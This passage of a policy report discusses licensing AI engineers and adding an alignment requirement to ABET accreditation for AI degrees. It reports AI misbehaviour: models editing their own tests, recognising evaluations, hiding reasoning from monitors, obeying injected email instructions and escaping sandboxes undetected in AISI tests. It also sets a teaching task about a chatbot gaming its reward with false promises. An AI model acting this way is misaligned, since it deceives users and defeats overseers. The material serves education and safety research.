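1. The work requires a lot of judgement because the science is uncertain.
2. Bad outcomes are unavoidable even when people do the work well.
3. Society needs the service despite those bad outcomes.

Bryan Choi, also a law professor, had earlier argued that software developers meet all three conditions, but is much less sure that people who train AI models do. They choose many of a model's settings by trial and error, which takes judgement, but much of their other work is routine, and experts may come to agree on how to do it. Bad outcomes are certainly unavoidable. Choi most doubts that the third condition is met, because in early 2024 AI was not yet essential the way medicine is. Until it was, Choi preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm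 they cause however careful they were. Courts treated early aircraft in much the same way.

Sharma reads Choi as objecting that the field is too young to have agreed standards, and replies that this is why it needs a profession to develop them. A supporter of software licensing had similarly argued in Communications of the ACM that licensing helps a field to mature. But Sharma's reply misses much of Choi's point. Choi regards disagreement among experts as a reason for customary care, and worries that AI work may turn out to be too standardised to need it.

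Choi's third condition has become easier to meet as more people have come to rely on AI. Choi also seems to have become more open to the idea. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, published later in 2024, says customary care is arguably a better fit for AI because AI practices are changing so quickly.

The two also disagree about whether an occupation must be licensed before malpractice law can apply to it. Sharma cites courts that refused to treat programmers as professionals partly because no state licensed them. Choi answers that courts applied malpractice law to doctors when medical education was still in disarray, so a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for malpractice law to apply. If Choi is right, courts could hold AI engineers to a professional standard without waiting for states to license them, but that would give universities no new reason to seek accreditation.

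A customary care standard could even protect bad practices. Suppose most companies release coding models without checking whether the models can edit their own tests. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could judge the whole industry careless. Under customary care, an engineer who skipped the check would have a fairly good defence, unless the omission was obviously unacceptable. Sharma's mandatory standards could remove that defence by requiring the check. Without them, malpractice law might make alignment work less urgent for engineers who follow common practice.

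### Who counts as an AI engineer

The ACM's task force had trouble deciding who would need a software engineering licence. It asked whether the law should cover testers, project managers and people who write a system's requirements, and whether using a spreadsheet counted as software engineering.

Sharma faces the same difficulty with AI. Training a model would clearly count, but compiling its training data or testing it might not. Sharma would leave the definition to the licensing board, which could change it as the field changed or create several levels of licence. Nurse practitioners now do some work that only doctors once did, and unlicensed engineers might later take over some tasks from licensed ones.

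That flexibility is sensible, but the choice would decide whether the licence had much to do with alignment. The people who write a coding model's automatic tests determine what it gets rewarded for. If the board treated testing as a minor task that anyone could do, the licence would leave out some of the people best placed to prevent the model from cheating. A narrower rule, modelled on construction, would license only the person who approves a release. It would be much easier to enforce but would give most other engineers no reason to study alignment.

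Academic researchers and open-source developers would not need a licence. Sharma compares them to medical researchers, who can work in a laboratory without practising medicine. The comparison is weaker for open-source models, because anyone can download one and use it straight away. Choi, by contrast, suggests that a licence might be useful because it would stop amateurs from casually making shoddy or malicious models.

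The research exemption could create a gap inside companies too. A frontier developer might describe months of training as research and bring in licensed engineers only when it prepared the model for sale. By then the model might already have learned to cheat. The board could prevent this by excluding from the exemption any training meant to lead to a commercial product.

### Entry barriers and work done elsewhere

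Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. Critics say licensing raises prices and keeps people out of these occupations without improving the service, and Sharma agrees that some of the rules are absurd. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. The reforms of medical education after 1905 show that exclusion can be serious even when patients benefit.

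Sharma replies that many critics generalise from the worst cases, and that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality themselves. To stop engineers from using the licensing board to limit competition, Sharma suggests that the board have as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones, and would rely on competition law to restrain it. Sharma also argues that licensing companies or models instead would favour the largest developers, who can best afford compliance.

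Choi suggests reducing the disruption by letting people who already work in AI qualify more easily. That would keep experienced engineers in their jobs, but it would also license many who had never studied alignment. Even if newcomers needed an accredited degree, most licence holders might have no alignment training for years.

A licensing requirement could also lead companies to move work to where it does not apply. Choi notes that shrinking the supply of AI workers raises concerns about competition with other countries, and that companies might hand work to outside contractors to avoid liability. Sharma's federal licence would spare engineers from needing one in every state, but it would not by itself stop a company from training its models abroad. Congress could address this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained. The engineer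 would need access to the training records, because misaligned behaviour can be hard to find in a finished model.

### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

No known American bill from 2025 or 2026 would require individual AI developers to hold a licence. Legislators have concentrated on companies, models and products. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, includes new laws in Illinois and New York on the safety measures that companies developing AI must take. In Hawaii, *SB 2923* (2026) would ban AI products from the state unless someone first submitted proof that they were safe.

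Several other measures on AI and professional licences restrict what chatbots may do. Tennessee and Idaho have limited how AI systems can present themselves as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. A New York bill described in CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession* would let people sue a chatbot's operator if they were harmed by following advice that only a licensed professional may give. These measures protect the existing licences of doctors, lawyers and therapists but would not require the engineers who build the chatbots to be licensed.

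## The new accreditation criteria for artificial intelligence degrees

ABET's criteria are the most likely place for a rule about teaching alignment, since no licence for AI engineers is expected. ABET has drafted its first criteria for degrees named artificial intelligence or machine learning, and plans to use them from the 2027–28 reviews. The draft criteria require some teaching on ethics and security but do not mention alignment or safety. A department could teach alignment under "responsible AI", but it could also pass without teaching it.

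ABET's computing commission approved the final text in July 2026. The only remaining vote was by the Computing Area Delegation, the ABET body with the final say on computing criteria. CSAB (2026), the ABET member society responsible for most computing subjects, expected the delegation to approve the text on 6 November. Neither CSAB nor ABET seems to have announced the result by early December.

### What the criteria require

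CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2025) gives the draft that went out for public comment in October 2025. It required at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework, about a third of a typical American bachelor's degree. The coursework had to cover seven fundamental topics:

- foundations such as reasoning and search
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
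- machine learning, including deep learning
- the design and implementation of AI systems
- system architecture and infrastructure
- "Ethics and responsible AI"

Students also had to study more advanced topics and at least one area that uses AI, and complete a major project. The draft did not set hours for any single topic, so ethics could take up very little of the 42 hours.

The final text, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), differs in several places.

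| | October 2025 draft | July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Added student outcome | Design and implement AI-based solutions | Design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions |
| 42 credit hours of | AI | AI and computing |
| Infrastructure topic | Architecture and infrastructure | Also covers workflows and the running of models in use |
| Ethics topic | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
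| Major project | Listed | Not listed |
| Mathematics and statistics | 9 hours, including data visualisation | 9 hours, without data visualisation |

The most useful change for alignment is probably the requirement that graduates be able to "evaluate" what they build. Departments will have to assess whether they can. But the criteria don't specify what an evaluation should look for. A student who measured how often a coding model passed its tests would have evaluated the model, even without checking whether it had cheated to pass them.

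"Secure" presumably means protecting AI systems from attackers, which a department could teach without mentioning misaligned behaviour. The missing project probably makes little difference, because ABET's general criteria require a comprehensive project in every bachelor's degree in computing, starting with the 2026–27 reviews.

### What would count as proof

A programme must show ABET that it meets each criterion. For the ethics topic, a department could show visitors the syllabus and some graded work from a separate course, or from a few lectures within a machine learning course. Either could pass, because the criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses".

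Lectures on biased hiring algorithms and data privacy would probably satisfy the relevant accreditation criteria. Evaluators of chemical engineering degrees may rely on course titles and catalogue descriptions, and there is little reason to expect a stricter check for artificial intelligence degrees.

The ethics topic is also a curriculum requirement, not a student outcome. A department must show that it covers the topic, but not that students learned anything about responsible AI in particular. It only has to assess them on the broader outcomes, such as ethical judgement in computing and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

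ABET is much more specific about cybersecurity degrees. Its criteria define eight areas that students must cover: data, software, component, connection, system, human, organisational and societal security. Component security, for example, includes the design, procurement, testing and maintenance of parts that go into larger systems. Students must also learn to apply six general concepts, including risk and adversarial thinking.

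A reviewer of a cybersecurity degree can ask where it covers each of the eight required areas, and a department that teaches nothing about component security would struggle to answer. If a reviewer of an AI degree asked where students learn to detect misaligned behaviour, the department could reply that ABET doesn't require it.

Security is the whole subject of a cybersecurity degree, so some extra detail is natural. Data science is a fairer comparison because ethics is only one of its many topics, as it is in AI. ABET's data science criteria require "Data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness". They don't set any hours for this either, but they do name two topics that a department must cover. The AI criteria could have named misaligned behaviour in the same way by adding a few words.

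The British Computer Society's ethics requirement for computing degrees is about as open-ended as ABET's ethics topic for AI degrees.

### Who could add an alignment clause

In October 2024 ABET made CSAB the lead society for AI and machine learning degrees, a role it already had for computer science and cybersecurity. CSAB then drafted the criteria, and a year later the delegation released them for comment until 15 June 2026.

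ABET sets out the procedure for changing program criteria in its policy manual. For an alignment clause in AI degrees, it would work roughly like this:

1. Someone sends a suggestion to ABET, which passes it to CSAB or another society assigned to the subject.
2. The society drafts a clause and asks the other societies assigned to the subject for their views and endorsement.
3. The computing commission's criteria committee approves all or part of the proposal, or returns it with advice.
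4. The commission votes on it.
5. The delegation votes to release it for public comment.
6. CSAB and the commission consider the comments and revise the text, and the delegation takes a final vote.

The easiest time to ask for an alignment clause was the comment period that ended in June 2026. The ethics topic gained the word "secure" between the October draft and the July text, so small additions were possible. CSAB had previously revised its data science criteria after public comment, and its criteria for two-year cybersecurity degrees after trial visits to some programmes.

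If the delegation has adopted the AI criteria, an alignment clause would have to start from the first step. If CSAB drafted one in time for the commission's July 2027 meeting and it then moved as fast as the AI criteria did, the final vote would come in autumn 2028, and visiting teams would first apply the clause in 2029–30. Drafting could take much longer. ABET says an earlier revision of the general computing criteria took a committee of 13 people three years.

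CSAB can also stop a proposal. ABET had published proposed changes to the computer science criteria that included "substantial coverage" of artificial intelligence. After reviewing public feedback, CSAB's board voted on 1 February 2025 not to advance any of the changes, so an accredited computer science degree can still leave out AI.

CSAB did not explain which objections had persuaded it. The proposal would have added six subjects, including software engineering, computer graphics and sustainable computing, so departments may have objected more to the amount of new material than to AI. A short clause on alignment would require less teaching time, but its supporters would still need to convince CSAB, and preferably some of the departments that would have to teach it.

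### Responsible use of AI in every computing degree

A separate proposal from July 2026 would apply to every accredited computing degree, whatever its name. Degrees must already cover the techniques, skills and tools of computing practice, and the proposal would add the words "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence". The delegation was due to vote on releasing the proposal at the same November meeting as the AI criteria. CSAB says a year of public comment will come before the final decision in autumn 2027.

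The proposal seems to be about graduates who use AI as a tool, since it refers to "use" and appears in a requirement about tools. A department could meet it by teaching students to check code that a chatbot has written, without teaching them to train a model or test one for misaligned behaviour.

Some of this teaching could still help with alignment. A student who learns to check whether a coding assistant fixed a bug or just edited the test is learning a habit that people who train coding models also need. During the comment period, anyone who wants more than this could ask for the wording "responsible development and use". Adding two words would be a much smaller request than adding a new topic, but departments would be free to decide what the words mean.

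The same proposals would define professional responsibilities as obligations "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". This would tie ABET's general ethics outcome more closely to documents such as the ACM's code. McNamara and colleagues found no evidence that showing developers the ACM's code changed their decisions, so the new definition may have little effect by itself.

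Another change would require the people mainly responsible for a curriculum to have suitable education or experience in the discipline. This could help if it put someone who understood the new material in charge of it, but a person can be well qualified in computing and know nothing about alignment.

Other proposals would make the criteria less prescriptive. CSAB wants to remove the terms "substantial coverage" and "exposure to" from the criteria for computer science degrees and for two-year information technology degrees. It says the change to the information technology criteria is meant to give programmes more flexibility. A long list of required alignment skills would go against this trend, so a short clause probably has a better chance of being adopted.

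### Diversity requirements that ABET withdrew

An accreditor can remove a requirement much faster than it can add one. ABET set up a committee on diversity and inclusion in 2015. By 2023 it was planning to add the subject to its criteria for computing and engineering, and it reported that 40 institutions, with 185 programmes in six countries, had volunteered for trial reviews that would not affect their accreditation. But several American states had proposed or passed laws against such requirements, and ABET said it was rethinking its timetable to avoid putting universities at legal risk.

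In October 2024, ABET (2024) announced that engineering degrees would need content that "ensures awareness of diversity, equity, and inclusion for professional practice", starting with the 2025–26 reviews. It also released a similar requirement for computing degrees for public comment.

Four months later, ABET's board removed all references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from the criteria. *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards* (Moody, 2025) quotes an email in which ABET blamed "heightened scrutiny of higher education and accreditation", including recent government directives and laws. The engineering requirement had taken nine years to adopt, and ABET withdrew it before any department had to meet it.

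ABET kept a more general requirement that universities provide a "respectful environment", which it defines as one where everyone is treated fairly and with dignity.

The trial reviews would be worth copying for alignment. ABET could ask volunteer departments, at no risk to their accreditation, to show how they teach students to test for misaligned behaviour. CSAB would then have real examples to work from when drafting a clause on alignment.

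### Federal pressure on accreditors

President Trump issued an executive order on accreditation in April 2025, two months after ABET dropped its diversity requirements. According to *American Bar Association ends DEI accreditation requirement for law schools*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, the order told the education secretary to consider suspending or ending the American Bar Association's role as the official accreditor of law schools. The order also criticised both main medical accreditors, the LCME and the ACGME. The Post Millennial reports that the bar association's council has since voted to eliminate its diversity requirement.

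Besides changing its standards, the ACGME told residency programmes in September 2025 that it had closed its diversity department and ended all related requirements, according to *Nation's largest medical residency accreditor closes DEI department, retires mandates* in Campus Reform, another conservative outlet. The LCME later dropped its requirement on unequal health care.

Pressure on accreditors has continued over other subjects. Moody (2026), in *Accreditation Panel Recommends Suspending APA, Punts on ABA*, reports that a federal advisory committee voted in September to recommend suspending recognition of the American Psychological Association's accreditor over alleged failures to address antisemitism. The committee again did not decide on the law school accreditor.

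Spitalniak reports that the federal rule taking effect in July 2027 will also require accreditors to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity.

The rule also concerns the professional associations behind many accreditors. Critics think these associations use accreditation to demand unnecessary training that makes degrees longer and more expensive. Blake (2026) explains in *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* that federally recognised accreditors of individual programmes will no longer be able to rely on such associations for money, staff, technology or office space. The American Veterinary Medical Association has already announced it will separate from its accrediting council.

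The rule probably won't apply to ABET, because it covers only accreditors that the education department recognises. ABET's manual bases its standing on licensing bodies, international agreements and a quality-management certificate, and does not mention federal recognition. ABET would otherwise be an obvious target for this part of the rule, because its program criteria come from professional societies. If the rule doesn't apply, CSAB can go on drafting criteria for AI degrees.

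Even so, ABET dropped its diversity requirements under political pressure. Its members' universities depend on public money and have to obey state laws, so ABET has good reason to avoid requirements that could threaten that funding or conflict with those laws.

The wording of a requirement could make alignment a political target, though it is not an obvious one. "Responsible AI" often includes fairness between racial groups, and an official who opposes diversity requirements might therefore object to it. That official would find it harder to object to a clause requiring students to check whether a model has cheated on its tests.

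## What an alignment requirement would teach and how it could be tested

A workable alignment requirement would name a few ways AI systems go wrong and make students find one in a running system. Some universities already teach much of this, though mostly in electives. Methods for overseeing AI models are changing fast, so a clause that prescribed particular ones would soon be out of date. A short clause about kinds of failure could last much longer, but many departments would struggle to find anyone to teach it.

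### What computing students learn now

The best-known guidelines for computer science degrees contain very little on alignment. The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI, an association of AI researchers, wrote a voluntary model curriculum called CS2023. As Eaton and Epstein explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, it recommends 16 hours of AI for every student, out of 270 hours of core material, while the 2013 version required no AI.

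Three of the 16 hours are for applications of AI and their effects on society, and students are meant to use them to discuss ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, is only in the extra material for students who study AI in depth. A student could therefore complete the core without seeing a model cheat to earn a reward. Departments also seem to choose which parts of the guidelines to follow, since *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found no record of a university applying them as a whole.

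*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) looked at nine examples of AI safety teaching, three of them in Japan. Those outside Japan usually covered how models work, how they fail and how to test them, while the Japanese ones concentrated on ethics and offered little technical practice. Nine examples can't show how common such courses are. The paper's rating of Princeton's practical work as limited is also doubtful, because the paper describes coding projects there that repeat or extend published safety research.

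Tan and colleagues then taught their own course at a Japanese science and engineering university. Thirty-five students met in 2024 for seven weekly sessions of three and a half hours each. They learned how generative models work and how training can reward the wrong thing. In groups, they chose a risk and wrote a plan for testing and reducing it. The course included no programming, so they didn't run the tests they had planned.

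Nineteen students answered a survey at the end of the course. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved its aim on ethics and safety reasoning, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues did not test students before and after the course, and they acknowledge that the survey cannot show what effect it had. One group's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is better evidence of ability but concerns only a few students. Some students wanted coding or short demonstrations.

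Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) was a more practical graduate course, taught by Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI. Its weekly topics included attacks on models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score). The head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants had to reproduce a published result on misaligned models before they could join. The fewer than 70 students admitted later reproduced the main result of another paper and added their own variation.

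Students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5 in Harvard's official evaluation (2025), compared with a department average of 3.99. The staff had picked students who were keen and could already do the first assignment, so an ordinary undergraduate class might find the course much harder.

A course on "AI safety" may not spend long on alignment. Four of the 16 lectures in UCSD's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) were about detecting or watermarking AI-generated material, and only one lecture title mentioned alignment. Stanford's CS120, which is open to undergraduates, focuses on interpretability, robustness and evaluations. MIT's eight-week reading group, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers flawed rewards directly but sets no work between meetings. A department could list any of these as safety teaching, but students would learn very different skills from each.

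### Training outside universities

People also learn alignment through short programmes run by non-profits. BlueDot Impact organises groups that study alignment or governance with a mentor, and the amount of technical practice depends on the track. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a coding bootcamp in London that lasts four or five weeks. ARENA 6.0, in autumn 2025, had 27 participants, who rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. ARENA 7.0 had 29 participants, who rated it at 9.7, and ARENA 8.0, in summer 2026, had 26, who rated it at 8.8.

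MATS, a research fellowship, has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort. LASR Labs, another research programme, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

These programmes choose applicants who already want such careers, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. MATS asked its alumni how much the fellowship had helped, and 123 replied, but successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to an analysis of the survey. None of the figures compares participants' skills with those of similar people who did not take part.

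### Five skills for a core

Existing courses and recent incidents suggest five skills that most machine learning students could practise on small systems.

Students would first learn to find objectives that reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. It can earn unlimited points by tipping the bin over and putting the same rubbish back in. A student should ask how the robot could most easily score highly before training it, then check whether it does so after training.

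Students would also learn that a model may recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, says frontier models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. For example, a test of whether a model misuses customer data might contain only four customers, all called Jane Doe, which could reveal that the data is fake. A student could swap in realistic records and see whether the model behaves worse.

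Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, but it can be incomplete. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A student changes only the postcode, and the model approves the loan. The postcode evidently mattered, though the written reasoning never mentioned it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor may fail to do even when the reasoning is accurate.

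A robust system keeps working as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile. An email assistant might sort a thousand ordinary messages correctly, then follow an instruction in the next one to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Students could write messages like that and count how often the assistant follows the instructions in them.

Finally, students would practise reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what followed when AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people. AISI published a report in August and paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming most of its work, it restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. A teacher could give students the log of a similar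 failure and ask them what happened, how anyone noticed and what should change.

### A clause and a student outcome

ABET's list of AI topics does not name misaligned behaviour, but it could add an item modelled on the chemical hazards clause:

> Training and evaluation of AI systems, including the hazards associated with flawed objectives and unreliable evaluations.

"Unreliable evaluations" is broad enough to cover misleading written reasoning, failures on unusual inputs and models that recognise when they are being tested. Incident reporting would fit better in guidance for evaluators, which is easier to change. The guidance could also state what does not count towards the requirement, such as a general lecture on AI ethics or an assignment that only measures accuracy.

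To make departments assess this, ABET would also need a student outcome:

> An ability to test an AI system for unintended behavior, identify its cause, and determine whether a correction has worked.

A short essay could not show that students can test a system and then check their own correction. If CSAB thought a new outcome was too much, it could add "including for unintended behavior" to the existing outcome about evaluating AI-based solutions.

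### A task that requires finding the flaw

Suppose a broadband company trains a chatbot to help customers whose connection has failed. The chatbot earns 1 point if the customer sends no further message within 24 hours, and loses 0.1 for each message it sends. The share of cases marked "resolved" rises from 62% to 91% during training.

Each student gets the reward code, the trained chatbot, 200 conversations, and company records showing engineer bookings and whether each connection worked the next day. The student has to decide only whether the company should release the chatbot. The instructions don't mention reward hacking, because nobody at work will tell the student to look for it.

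A student who reads the highest-scoring conversations will see the chatbot repeatedly promise that an engineer will call. The bookings show that none of these calls was ever scheduled. Customers stop writing because they are waiting for the call, and the company counts them as satisfied.

The student can then use the records to estimate each approach's reward. All the figures below are invented. The corrected reward gives the point only if the connection works the next day, and keeps the penalty for messages.

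| What the chatbot does | Messages | Customer stops writing | Connection works next day | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and repairs the fault | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Promises an engineer but books nobody | 1 | 95% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Tells the customer to wipe the router's settings | 1 | 60% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Under the original reward, a false promise earns an average of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 points, more than twice as much as a proper repair. After the first correction, false promises earn almost nothing, but wiping the router earns the most, even though it deletes the customer's passwords and other settings. A student who stops there would still train a bad chatbot.

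A marking scheme could give most of the credit for evidence about this particular system:

| What the student does | Marks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Explains that a reward can differ from what the developers want | 2 |
| Identifies the false promises and proves them from the records | 6 |
| Shows why the original reward favours them | 4 |
| Proposes a new reward and shows that it no longer favours false promises | 4 |
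| Tests the new reward for other ways to cheat and reports the results | 4 |

With a pass mark of 12, a student who can only define reward hacking gets 2 and fails, but one who proves the false promises and explains why the reward favours them passes even without a good correction.

Some students might learn to claim that every system is cheating. The department could therefore include a second chatbot with no planted flaw, and take marks off students who, without evidence, recommend against releasing it.

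Students could also give the whole task to an AI model, which may well find the flaw. The Harvard teaching assistant wanted assignments that were "hard to do and easy to verify", but suspected that AI tools might eventually make reproducing papers too easy. To check for this, the examiner could hold a ten-minute conversation and ask whether removing the penalty for messages would fix the original reward. It would not, because a false promise would still earn 0.95 and a proper repair 0.80. A student who did the work should be able to explain that quickly.

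The department should also give students a version of the task before the course. If most already pass, the course isn't adding much. Even a large improvement would not show that students will run the check at work.

### Whether the field is settled enough

People who think a standard would be premature can point to how much changed in 2026. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated this weakness as reassuring because it makes models easier to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that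 make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites AISI figures on the maths problems models can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check work that the model doesn't write down.

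AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to confine them. In the weakest sandbox, with a monitor that saw only the model's actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try (64% of Mythos 5.2's runs), and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The result is still a reason not to teach students to trust a monitor just because it worked on earlier models.

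Standards change much more slowly than the field. Eaton and Epstein say that large language models came into wide use during the 18 months between the first draft of CS2023 and the final version, and the guidelines are supposed to last ten years. AISI's May report, which drew on 25 interviews, found that experts disagree about whether models will start to reason entirely in internal states that people cannot read, and about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says researchers still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work.

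The case for introducing a requirement now is that kinds of failure change more slowly than the methods for catching them. Harvard's reading list on reward hacking and deception goes back to 2017, before any of today's chatbots existed. The useful habits are also fairly stable: looking for the easiest way to earn the reward, varying the test to see whether the behaviour changes, and testing the correction. AISI kept testing new models instead of assuming that old safeguards still worked, so it noticed that monitoring was getting weaker.

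Methods for making models easier to monitor may also improve. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This training made all three models it was tried on easier to monitor, after earlier training had made them harder to monitor. Engineers need to test a monitor whether or not such methods succeed, which is a reason to teach testing.

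The case for acting now is stronger for a short clause about failures than for one that prescribes methods. If a clause required students to monitor a model's written reasoning, departments could be left teaching that method after it stopped working. ABET could avoid this by keeping methods out of the criteria and letting CSAB update a list of suggested skills every year. The kinds of failure will also need occasional revision, since a list from 2017 would probably have left out models that recognise when they are being tested.

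### Who would teach it

Many computing departments would have nobody ready to teach this material. Harvard's course had a professor who also works at a frontier developer, four teaching fellows, and guest speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The head teaching assistant spent a lot of time on the course, met most of the project groups, and doubts it would have gone as well with undergraduates. The assistant thinks lesser-known speakers might do nearly as well, but someone still has to supervise the projects.

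Experiments also cost money. Harvard offered about $50 per group for the smaller projects and $500 for each final project, though most students used much less. UCSD relied partly on the company Thinking Machines for access to model-training tools.

Non-profit programmes could supply some teachers, but not many soon. The three most recent ARENA rounds trained 82 people in total. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* shows 73 universities with an AI major, so even if every participant wanted to teach, there would be about one for each university. ARENA aims to prepare people for technical safety work, which can pay far better than teaching.

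Shared exercises would ease the shortage of teachers. A small group of experts could build twenty systems with planted flaws, write marking notes for each, and replace the systems as students passed the answers around. A lecturer who knows machine learning but not alignment could learn to mark the broadband task in an afternoon, though inventing a good task would take much longer. Lecturers could also use free material. Harvard's lectures are on YouTube, and *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes a public course for people who already know some machine learning. But good materials did not end the shortage of teachers in chemical engineering.

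Without capable teachers, a requirement could do harm. A department might rename a lecture on watermarking, pass its review and advertise its graduates as trained in alignment. An employer who believed this might stop training new engineers to look for flawed rewards, or let them approve a model without a second check. The graduates might be overconfident too, since most of the Japanese students who replied felt they had learned to reason about safety, although nobody had tested whether they could.

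CSAB could make it harder for departments to meet the requirement only on paper by asking each one for a few anonymous student answers to a common task, including one that barely passed. It could publish a selection without naming the universities. Employers would then have a better idea of the minimum an accredited graduate can do and could decide what they still need to teach.

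## Who would be reached, and how soon

An alignment requirement in ABET's criteria would reach only a minority of the people who build machine learning systems, because many of them studied abroad, studied something other than computing, or went to universities that don't seek accreditation for their computing degrees. The first students to spend a whole degree under such a requirement would graduate in about 2033. AI already writes most of the code at one frontier developer, so those graduates may do very different work from today's engineers.

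### Where practitioners come from

No recent survey seems to show what degrees machine learning practitioners hold, so the next best guide is a count of the degrees that could prepare someone for the work. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) sorted the degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 by their relevance to AI. Of the relevant degrees, 42% were in engineering, 37% in computing and 14% in mathematics and statistics. The rest were in subjects such as physics, biology and linguistics.

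Engineering comes first partly because the count includes work on hardware, which brings in subjects such as chemical engineering. Only 55% of the relevant degrees related to software. Even if every computing degree belongs in that group, computing makes up only about two-thirds of it (37 ÷ 55). A new clause in ABET's computing criteria would not change the training of a physicist or mathematician who moves into machine learning.

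Employers also need more people than universities produce. From 2015 to 2022, job advertisements for AI software work grew by about 32% a year, while relevant bachelor's and master's degrees grew by about 8%. Many of the people who filled those jobs must have come from other occupations or countries.

International students earned 11% of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees in the United States in 2022, about half of the master's degrees, and 59% of the doctorates. Most of those who earned graduate degrees probably got their bachelor's degrees in their home countries. China and India each award more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, and China also awards more doctorates.

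There is even less information about frontier developers. There seems to be no public figure for how many of their technical staff have doctorates. Briefly's *New ranking* reports a count of OpenAI employees by university, based on online professional profiles. Stanford leads by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. An employee counted under a university could have a bachelor's degree or a doctorate from it, and of the two, ABET accredits only bachelor's degrees. OpenAI has also hired researchers straight from high school, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

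### Which degrees ABET accredits

ABET's *2025 Accreditation Statistics* (2026) lists 673 accredited bachelor's degrees in computing worldwide, 438 of them in computer science. *Rethinking ABET Accreditation of Computer Science Degree Programs* (Fisher, 2017) counts 287 accredited computer science degrees in the United States, and *The State of the Practice Integrating Security* (Schilling, 2025) gives 359 for 2023.

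Schilling took a random sample of 81 of those 359, which produced 6,012 graduates a year, or 74 each on average. If the rest are similar, accredited computer science degrees produce about 27,000 graduates a year. American universities award roughly 110,000 bachelor's degrees in computing annually, so about a quarter are in accredited computer science. Adding accredited degrees in cybersecurity, information technology and information systems would raise that share somewhat. The estimate is rough because the sampled programmes had anywhere from 3 to 582 graduates, and a few very large ones could change it a lot.

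Public universities are much more likely than private ones to seek accreditation, at least in California. Fisher found that about 60% of the state's public universities with a computer science degree had it accredited, compared with 4 of about 50 private ones.

Many of the most famous departments also go without accreditation. In 2018 Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues, in *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs*, looked up 21 leading American computer science departments and found that 12 had no accreditation, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Harvard and the University of Washington. MIT, Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Michigan were among the nine that did. Some departments may have gained or dropped accreditation since. The computer science degree at the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school is also accredited, according to its *Accreditation* page.

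Stanford's computer science department used to tell prospective students that accreditation "has no practical significance whatsoever in computer science". Its associate chair told Fisher that this was true for Stanford because employers already trusted its graduates, but might not be true elsewhere. Oudshoorn and colleagues point out a drawback of not being accredited. Stanford and the University of Texas had both attracted headlines because their computer science students could graduate without studying ethics, which ABET has required for decades.

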